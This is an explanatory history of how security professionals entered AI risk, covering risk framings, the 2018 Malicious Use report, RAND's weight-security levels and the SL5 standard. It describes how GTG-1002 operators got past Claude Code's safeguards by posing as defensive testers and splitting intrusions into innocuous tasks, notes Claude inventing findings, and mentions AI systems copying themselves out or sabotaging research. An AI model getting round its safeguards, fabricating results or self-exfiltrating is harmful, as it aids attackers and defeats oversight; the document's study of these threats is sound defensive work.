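# How Cybersecurity and National Security Professionals Entered AI Risk

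## Three ways of describing AI risk, and what security professionals do

AI risk commonly means the harm that artificial intelligence systems could do, from a wrong medical diagnosis to the loss of human control over machines more capable than their makers. Until the late 2010s, the people who studied the more serious harms were mostly computer scientists and philosophers. From about 2017, some researchers and officials began to describe part of the problem in security terms, such as attackers, break-ins to computer systems and rival states. Over the following years, people with careers in cybersecurity, intelligence and defence also began working on AI risk, bringing their own working methods. It is hard to tell how much the security language attracted them, because AI systems became much better at breaking into computers over the same period.

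### Accident, misuse and structure

By early 2019, most discussions divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the national security website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this division and argued that it was incomplete. Misuse risk, in their account, is the possibility that people will use AI unethically. The clearest cases are those where people intend harm, such as faking video for political disruption, automating phishing, or using a small drone that finds its own target. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

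Their addition was structural risk. AI can change the situation in which people compete, so that even competent and well-meaning people feel pressure to make dangerous choices. The essay's historical parallel is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to bring on the war and widen it, though the trains ran exactly as their builders intended. (Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.)

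The difference is whether the danger would largely disappear if one person had behaved differently. For misuse, that person is the attacker, and for an accident, it is usually an engineer who could have been more careful. When the cause is structural, someone else would have done much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

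The same event can fit more than one description. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

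How people describe a power cut affects what they do next. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted security guidance that covers electricity grids that use AI to balance loads, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose one such grid cuts off a city on a January night. The table gives three hypothetical explanations, and its last column lists the experts each approach tends to call on, based on Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

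| Framing | Why the lights went out | What might have prevented it | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The AI system had learned from mild winters, misjudged demand in extreme cold and disconnected the wrong lines | Wider testing, and a system that hands over to a human operator in unfamiliar conditions | Machine-learning scientists and engineers |
| Misuse | Someone used an AI model to help write an attack on the grid operator's network | Limits on who can use such models, better network defences, prosecution | Specialists in technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, such as biotechnology |
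| Structural | AI forecasts let every operator run with less spare capacity, and price competition punished any that kept more | A rule on minimum reserves that binds all operators | Social scientists and historians |

Computer security is missing from the last column. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that people worried about misuse wanted to learn from biotechnology, although the 2018 Malicious Use report had already pointed to computer security. Their essay discusses hacking mainly as a structural problem. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into one another's networks early, and a crisis between them could escalate faster.

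Some cases fall between the categories. If the grid operator knew that nobody had tested the system in severe cold and switched it on anyway, "accident" sounds too forgiving and "misuse" too harsh. Commenters on a LessWrong post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), raised this problem of negligence. One of them, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replied that people do blame companies for accidents involving their products; they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and still hold Boeing responsible.

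Another case that is hard to classify matters more for the history of the security professions. An attacker who uses no AI could feed false meter readings to the grid's own AI system until it disconnects the city. This is neither an accident, because the attack is deliberate, nor misuse, because the attacker targets the AI rather than using it as a weapon. The security framing, which describes AI risk in terms of adversaries and what they want to damage or steal, covers this case as well as misuse, theft and espionage.

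The three-way division has lasted, with changes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, sorts the risks into malicious use, which includes cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks. The systemic category only loosely resembles the structural one. The report's two chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe began with nuclear deterrence.

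### What the two professions do

Cybersecurity practitioners work with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a system that an attacker can use, and exploits, which are the code or techniques that use them.

Penetration testers break into an organisation's systems with its permission and report how they got in. Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in software, often software that millions of people run, and commonly write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. A company's chief information security officer has a broader job, which is to decide what most needs protecting, pay for the defences, and take charge when they fail.

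National security staff work for governments, and their adversaries are mostly other states. Intelligence analysts assess what foreign governments can do and what they intend. Signals agencies, such as the National Security Agency in the United States and GCHQ in Britain, intercept foreign communications and help defend their own government's networks. Defence officials plan for conflicts and decide what the armed forces buy. National security work overlaps with cybersecurity, since signals agencies employ their own vulnerability researchers. But a researcher in a private firm will usually want a flaw repaired, whereas a signals agency may keep it secret to use it.

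Both professions assume that somebody is trying to make things go wrong. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use an example from communications to explain what this assumption changes. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch random errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that noise has damaged the text. This safety measure fails against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message and calculates a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice needs a security measure, a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

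For the same reason, the two camps treat probability differently. Engineers who worry about accidents can use failure data to estimate how often a fault will occur. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that would happen by chance one time in a million may happen every time once an attacker can trigger it deliberately. Security professionals therefore prefer to plan for the worst case, and take little reassurance from how rarely a failure has happened before.

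### Three meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack. Lin and colleagues define it as a system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. An attacker might plant bad examples in a model's training data, or hide instructions in text that the model will later read. Many attacks target the model's safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, which stop it from giving harmful help. An attack that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak.

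The dispute over jailbreaks illustrates the two ways of thinking. Critics say that when a jailbroken chatbot explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak does little harm. Qi and colleagues answer that, from a security point of view, the broken safeguard is a failure whether or not the instructions would work. They argue that it is better to learn how to defend safeguards on weak models, because the potential harm will grow as models become more capable. The critics may well be right about any particular answer, but their objection does not rebut the security argument.

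"AI security" also commonly means using AI to attack or defend computers, even if the software being targeted has no AI in it. *AI security*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Anthropic, an AI company that in April 2026 delayed the release of its model Mythos, which the company said had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

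The phrase can also mean protecting AI companies from theft. The main target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a leading model is expensive, but anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. The routes 80,000 Hours mentions range from side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from the physical behaviour of a chip, to an employee copying files to a personal account.

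NIST divides its draft guidance into securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The first heading matches the first meaning, and the other two cover the defensive and offensive sides of the second, but theft from AI developers has no heading of its own. The three meanings require different expertise. A specialist in fooling image classifiers may know little about catching spies among a company's staff, and a vulnerability researcher can use an AI model to find flaws in a web browser without knowing much about how the model works.

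### Two research communities before 2018

Researchers had studied attacks on machine-learning models for years before AI risk became a security topic. Qi and colleagues cite early papers from 2014 by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, which showed that small, deliberate changes to an input could make a model misclassify it. In images, these changes could be too slight for a person to notice. These researchers thought in terms of attackers and defences, but they were usually protecting a particular classifier.

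Research on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want, had another origin. Lin and colleagues trace it to worries from the mid-2000s about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Such a machine could be dangerous without a human attacker, because it might pursue the wrong goal with great skill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) applied some of these concerns to present-day systems. It focused on accidents, such as damaging side effects and unsafe exploration, and acknowledged security as a separate but closely related field.

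The separation lasted well beyond 2018. Qi and colleagues found it in research funding. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded defences against deception through a separate programme. In 2021, a workshop on security and safety in machine learning still called for the two communities to work together. These examples don't measure how many researchers worked on both problems, and some did, but they show that the two fields had different aims and often different funders, which would leave few people with a reason to belong to both.

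### The "security mindset" dialogues

An early attempt to bring an idea from computer security into AI risk came from the alignment side. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the alignment research group and had written about the dangers of AGI since the early 2000s. In it, a computer security professional called Coral explains her trade to a philanthropist called Amber. The phrase "security mindset" comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier. He once opened a children's ant farm with a friend and found a card to post to the company, which would then send the ants. He was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address he wrote down.

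Coral uses a calculation to show why an adversary matters. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has roughly a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would run until the end of the universe without trouble. But an intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find a bad input.

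Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. He calls the easier one ordinary paranoia, in which a programmer imagines an attack and blocks it. For example, a programmer who worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords encrypts the file and hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker might find a way to make it do so. The deeper skill is to design a system that doesn't depend on the file staying secret. The computer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that it can check a typed password against but cannot turn back into the password, so a thief who reads the file still has no password to type in. Amber objects that this is a cleverer trick, not a different kind of thinking. Coral concedes that the boundary is fuzzy but keeps the distinction.

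Yudkowsky applies the lesson of the password example to AGI. He describes telling someone that a system might improve itself overnight, and the other person thought a very rapid gain in power unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the design should not depend on that guess. He argues that the system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked it, so that it does no harm whether the change takes a month or a millisecond.

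Yudkowsky took a method from security and changed it by applying it to the accident framing. In his dialogue, Coral tells Amber, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." By optimisation she means any process that searches hard for particular outcomes, and a powerful AI system could be such a process with no human enemy behind it. The argument had little to do with spies, thieves or hostile states, and in 2017 there was no AGI for a penetration tester to test.

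The follow-up, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, came closer to arguing for hiring practitioners. Amber has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and she hopes to add a security adviser. Coral replies that one adviser with little authority cannot help. For something as hard as a new secure operating system, she would want three experienced security professionals working full time, one of them a co-founder. She also expects the secure version of a novel project to take at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less.

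There is little sign that practitioners responded, but the phrase "security mindset" caught on. In a guide written more than eight years after the dialogues, 80,000 Hours lists a strong security mindset among the traits it looks for in recruits. It also warns them that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience.

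## The 2018 Malicious Use report and its call to learn from computer security

The year after Yudkowsky's dialogues, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), set out the misuse framing at length. It covered how people might use AI to do deliberate harm within about five years, and how to prevent it. Yudkowsky had borrowed the security mindset for a danger with no human enemy, whereas the report dealt with criminals, terrorists and repressive governments.

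The 2018 report defined malicious use loosely, as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It left accidents to existing research on AI safety. It also left out system-level threats, such as rival developers cutting corners on safety, although it called them "real, important, and urgent". Allan Dafoe, one of its authors, returned to these threats a year later in the Lawfare essay on structural risk.

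### Who wrote it

The report began in February 2017 at a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, participants worked in groups, first on possible attacks and then on defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others then drafted the report and sent it to the participants and outside experts for comment. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 14 institutions behind the final version.

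The title page gives each author's employer, which is a rough guide to profession. The table counts people with two employers under the first.

| Field | Employer | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Research on extreme risks | Future of Humanity Institute; Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 11 |
| Other university research, including computing, law and politics | Six authors at various universities | 6 |
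| AI development | OpenAI | 3 |
| Computer security | Endgame, a security company | 2 |
| Defence policy | Center for a New American Security, a think-tank | 2 |
| Digital rights | Electronic Frontier Foundation | 1 |
| Grant-making | Open Philanthropy Project | 1 |

On this count, four of the 26 worked in security or defence. The two from Endgame, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, had helped train a program that altered malicious files to get them past antivirus software. A looser count would add three of the university researchers: Heather Roff and Rebecca Crootof, who had written on autonomous weapons, and Thomas Zeitzoff, who studied social media in conflicts.

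Security people were therefore involved from the start, but they were a minority, and both chairs came from the institutes on extreme risks. Neither Filar nor Hyrum Anderson is among the workshop's 36 listed participants, so they probably joined during the writing. The list does include Ross Anderson, a security specialist at Cambridge who was not an author.

### From cheaper attacks to new ones

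The argument starts from the claim that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and systems can serve good or harmful ends. A program that looks for vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. AI researchers may therefore be unable to avoid harmful applications just by choosing harmless projects.

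The report also considers how AI could make attacks cheaper. Brundage and colleagues call an AI system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to extract money or information. Ordinary phishing sends much the same message to many people and is profitable even though very few fall for it. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one person, works better but takes skilled research. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers can send tailored messages to many people. More people can then carry out attacks, do so more often, and target victims who were once not worth the effort.

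AI could also make new attacks possible. No team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm by hand, and few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly. Defenders who adopt AI also take on its weaknesses. For example, slight changes to a stop sign can cause a self-driving car to misread it.

The Malicious Use report predicted from these properties that, if defenders failed to prepare, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace to a culprit and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. It therefore called on researchers and governments to act before the harm appeared.

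They sorted the threats into three domains and wrote short fictional scenarios for each:

- **Digital security.** Researchers use neural networks to improve fuzzing, a way of finding flaws by feeding a program many altered inputs. Large companies benefit first. A year or two later, criminals use the method to update a piece of ransomware called WannaLaugh, which locks people out of their phones and laptops. Tens of millions of victims have to pay €300 each.
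- **Physical security.** A cleaning robot follows the German finance ministry's own robots into the building and spends some time sweeping corridors. When it recognises the finance minister, it drives up to her and a hidden bomb explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where somebody paid cash.
- **Political security.** A man angry about corruption posts rants online and buys materials for a protest, including smoke bombs. The next day a police officer comes to his office because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him.

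The last scenario is unlike most writing on national security, because the state is the attacker.

### Four recommendations

The authors worried about a vicious circle. Policymakers who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, and researchers might avoid the whole subject for fear that it would damage their field's reputation and bring cuts in funding or premature regulation. Their recommendations, in brief, were:

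1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence their priorities, and contact the relevant people when they foresee harmful applications.
3. The AI field should import good practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
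4. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

Brundage and colleagues listed national security experts and cybersecurity researchers who had not yet engaged with AI among the people they wanted to reach under their fourth recommendation. This was, at least on paper, an invitation to both professions. OpenAI repeated it in its launch statement, where it also told AI researchers to "learn from cybersecurity".

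### What AI researchers could learn

The first of the report's four research areas, "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community", covered several practices, some more ready for use than others.

Of these practices, workshop participants considered only red teaming clearly valuable. Academics had published many attacks on machine-learning models, but systematic testing of AI systems in real use had only just begun. The authors wanted developers to use red teams extensively, especially for critical systems, and AI companies later adopted a modified form of the practice.

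Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Computer scientists had done this for seL4, the small core of an operating system, but many at the workshop doubted that it would work for modern AI, which is much more complex. It is also difficult to write down exactly what the system should do, which has to happen before the proof begins. Hardware looked more promising, because chip makers had used formal methods for decades.

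Under responsible disclosure, now more often called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately and the company releases a patch. The Malicious Use report asked what the equivalent of a patch would be for an AI system, which may have no faulty line of code to correct. It also asked whether people should presume all AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private reporting unnecessary. Companies and researchers have since had to work out their own answers.

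The proposed security tools would let developers check for common problems during their normal work. One might generate deceptive inputs automatically, and another might detect an outsider trying to copy a model by sending it many queries.

The idea for secure hardware was more ambitious. A chip could release a copy of a trained model only after deleting the original, which would keep the number of copies fixed. As far as the authors knew, nobody had developed secure processors specifically for AI, and secure processors in general cost much more than ordinary ones.

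A second research area, on openness, also drew on computer security. Security researchers often publish proof that a flaw exists without releasing a working exploit, and the authors asked whether AI researchers should sometimes withhold some of their work in a similar way. One option was "central access", in which customers use a model through its owner's service without receiving the model itself. The authors warned that companies might cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served their commercial interests.

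### Whether attackers or defenders would gain

The 2018 Malicious Use report analysed the long-run balance between attack and defence but acknowledged that it had not resolved the question. It looked more than five years ahead, to a period when malicious uses of AI would be common but people would still take part in both attack and defence.

The authors saw some advantages for defenders. The features that make attacks cheap also make defences cheap, and a company such as Google can improve one spam filter for all its users. Large technology firms have an incentive to protect their customers, and many basic security measures for AI systems had not yet been tried. But small businesses and poorer states cannot pay for tailored defences. In the WannaLaugh story, fully patched systems mostly resist the infection, while older phones and cheap connected devices do not. The authors also thought people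 would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking.

The 2018 Malicious Use report said that any balance between rival states, or between criminals and police, was likely to be short-lived. Its authors also disagreed among themselves, and thought many of the disagreements would last until there was more data.

### The charge of techno panic

Critics responded within days. *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), a sarcastic blog post, began by saying that only a fool would dare criticise such an august set of institutions. It noted that 38 of the report's 100 pages dealt with what could go wrong. The Guardian's *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018) opened with the report's exploding cleaning robot and described the report as one of a series of studies warning about AI.

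The charge of alarm without evidence had some basis. The authors acknowledged that there was "no publicly documented evidence" of AI-based attacks, and cited experiments by well-meaning researchers instead. At the security firm ZeroFox, for example, researchers had built a system that automatically wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and many recipients clicked on its links. The authors also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. When one of the authors asked Admiral Mike Rogers, director of the National Security Agency, about AI in cybersecurity, he replied, "It is not the if, it's only the when to me." The survey responses and Rogers's reply were informed predictions rather than observations of attacks. The authors added that attacks might already be happening unnoticed, since a phishing email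 rarely shows whether a person or a program wrote it. They were right about phishing emails, but the same difficulty made their claim hard to test.

They published anyway, mainly to draw attention to areas that needed research, and argued that uncertainty "should not paralyse us from taking precautionary action". Their precedents included the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists promoted a pause in some genetic experiments while they worked out how to contain the risks. OpenAI wrote that it had spent two years developing internal policies and now wanted a wider discussion. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, said that hype about AI had outstripped fact for decades but no longer did.

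The case for precaution does not depend on attacks having already happened. But the publicity was less careful than the report, which warned that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts. The Cambridge announcement used the phrase "clear and present danger".

### The forecasts after seven years

The best-documented test of the 2018 report's digital forecasts came in late 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

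The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Human operators chose a target, and their own software split the intrusion into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. To get past the model's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. This exploited the dual-use problem, because penetration testers and spies make many of the same requests.

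In one sequence, the AI spent one to four hours mapping a network, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

This fits the 2018 report's central forecast that AI would do skilled work for attackers and let them pursue more targets at once. The group relied mostly on open-source tools and wrote its own software mainly to connect them. The operators still had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes overstated or invented findings, including passwords that did not work.

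Other predictions were less accurate. The campaign came more than two years after the report's five-year window had closed, though within the "five to ten years" that Ó hÉigeartaigh had mentioned at the launch. Brundage and colleagues had also expected AI to enable more people to carry out attacks, but GTG-1002 was well resourced. Anthropic believes that less experienced groups can now do similar things, but this is also a forecast. AI also did not prevent the company from naming a culprit. The attackers had used accounts on Anthropic's service, so the company had records of their activity and could ban them. This is an advantage of central access, which the 2018 report had suggested exploring. However, Anthropic's description of the campaign does not give the evidence for the attribution or name the victims, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

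The forecast that AI would speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities also looks more plausible than it did in 2018. The flaws that Anthropic says its later model Mythos found go well beyond the fuzzing in the WannaLaugh story, although this is also a developer's claim about its own product. Reports of misuse have become more common. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 GTG labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The labels alone do not show how many of those cases were cyberattacks or how much of the work the AI did.

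## Rival states, stolen models and the security of AI companies

The second strand of the security framing concerns states that want to steal the models themselves. Anthropic could ban the GTG-1002 attackers because they used its service, but a government that stole a copy of a model could run it on its own computers, where the developer couldn't see how it was used.

### The argument and its weak points

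The case for treating AI companies as targets for espionage goes roughly like this:

1. The most capable models give whoever holds them a strategic advantage.
2. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.
3. AI companies cannot yet stop a well-resourced intelligence service from copying them.
4. Safety plans therefore fail if a state steals the model.

A stolen model would give a rival the greatest advantage if it could do AI research itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, uses a company close to fully automating its research as a primary use case, because such a model could quickly help to build a better one. But the advantage may not last. *After Mythos*, from the policy research institute IAPS, estimates that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the US frontier. If so,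 a stolen model would save a Chinese developer less than a year, and the developer would still need a great many chips to use it widely. How much these limits matter depends on whether automated research makes a lead of a few months decisive, which nobody knows.

The focus on weights owes much to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The report also cites leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, though no state is known to have been behind either.

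However, weights can take up terabytes, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. If a company fitted a device that limited the outgoing connection to one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to send out one terabyte, which would give the company time to notice.

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead if rivals learned the methods and know-how that make its models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, examines these methods and know-how. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of the company's model, a technique called distillation.

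Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable state attackers. Intruders had already broken into Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies, despite their heavy spending on security. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-lead of the group drafting the SL5 standard guessed that most leading AI companies were just completing the second of RAND's five security levels and moving towards the third.

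Much of this evidence is expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and they disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought third-level measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but it may well be true, and it would help explain why there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model.

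The claim that theft undermines safety plans is strongest for plans to prevent misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that access to the weights lets people remove most safeguards. Filters and account checks run on the developer's service, so they don't apply to a thief's private copy, and further training can stop the model from refusing requests. The effect of theft on other plans is less clear. A state might guard a stolen model as closely as its developer did, because it would not want terrorists to have it either. Safeguards may also help for only a limited time if other developers soon release similar models openly, and according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the known frontier Chinese models are already open. Theft would do more damage to a plan in which a careful developer stays ahead and uses its lead to work on safety.

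### RAND's five levels

Nevo and colleagues wanted a common scale for companies and governments, because "secure" means little without a specified attacker. They defined five categories of attacker, which they call operational capacities, and a matching security level (SL) for each.

They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each category of attacker, against an average technology company with only basic security. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it blocks scores above 1. The team adjusted the results after discussing them further with the experts.

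| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Examples of attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual criminals, skilled groups on low-priority jobs | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
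| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations at any time | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much attention the attacker gives the target. The leading states can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a few targets. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5-type operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, whereas one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would stop most of its attackers.

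SL3 is the first level to address insiders. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

Nevo and colleagues also listed urgent steps, most of which companies could complete within about a year. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and hiring outside teams to imitate real attackers. They concluded that SL5, the level needed against the strongest states, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Because the measures for SL5 might take five years to develop, they urged companies to start early.

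### What companies and the SL5 Task Force have done

Many developers now say publicly that they will protect their model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts 11 companies whose safety policies cover the subject. RAND's scale is also more widely used now, but the companies have been slower to promise protection against states.

Google DeepMind began recommending security levels for particular model capabilities in February 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, raised the standard for misuse risks to what the company calls Security Level 2+. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

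Anthropic has been more explicit about the difficulty. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it quoted RAND's assessment of SL5 to illustrate that one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards alone (Anthropic, 2026). The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once models can, for example, automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level by itself, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

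That worry about pausing is reasonable, but it applies less well to theft, because good security protects a company's own weights whatever its rivals do. But spies who fail at one company can try a less guarded competitor with a similar model, so one company's spending on security may do little for the world as a whole. Anthropic has promised "moonshot" research into new kinds of security and reported in April 2026 that these projects had begun.

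The most detailed plan for resisting attacks by states comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Contributors to its draft standard include Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though the Task Force says that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to.

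In the March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no connection to the outside world. It keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers must be carried by hand on encrypted storage devices. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

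Much of the rest comes from government practice. The buildings would follow parts of the US rules for rooms where officials handle highly classified information, including shielding to stop electronic signals from leaking out. Staff would go through five tiers of vetting, and nobody could work alone in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without new legal powers. They also say that the limit on data transfers could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

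The draft also briefly treats AI systems as possible insiders. A model that tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research would face many of the same barriers as a spy. The draft thus brings the accident framing's concern with misaligned systems into a security plan, but it contains no measures designed only for that case.

The Task Force may not finish in time. Its web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research unless something changes. Since the draft, NIST (2026) has put both the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a July workshop on data-centre security. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that companies could already build SL5 facilities with proven technology. These facilities would run only finished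 models, so they would not protect a model during training. Their fixed software and very limited connections would suit a government emergency service better than a popular chatbot.

### Making the case to national security readers

Officials had heard AI described as a contest between states well before they heard much about model weights. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice-chair. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it. They wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to protect its research from theft. They were concerned with the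 whole technology base, and the theft of a single model was not yet central.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027. He accused the leading AI companies of treating security as an afterthought and leaving their secrets open to the Chinese state. He worried at least as much about the theft of research methods as about the theft of model weights. He thought a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down and make a dangerous system safe, and that theft could erase that lead. He expected the US government to eventually take charge of AGI development.

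Gideon Futerman replied in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) that Aschenbrenner's account could help cause the race it described. The two disagree mainly about what governments should do. Aschenbrenner's case for better security at AI companies holds without his predicted dates or a government project, although his urgency depends on them.

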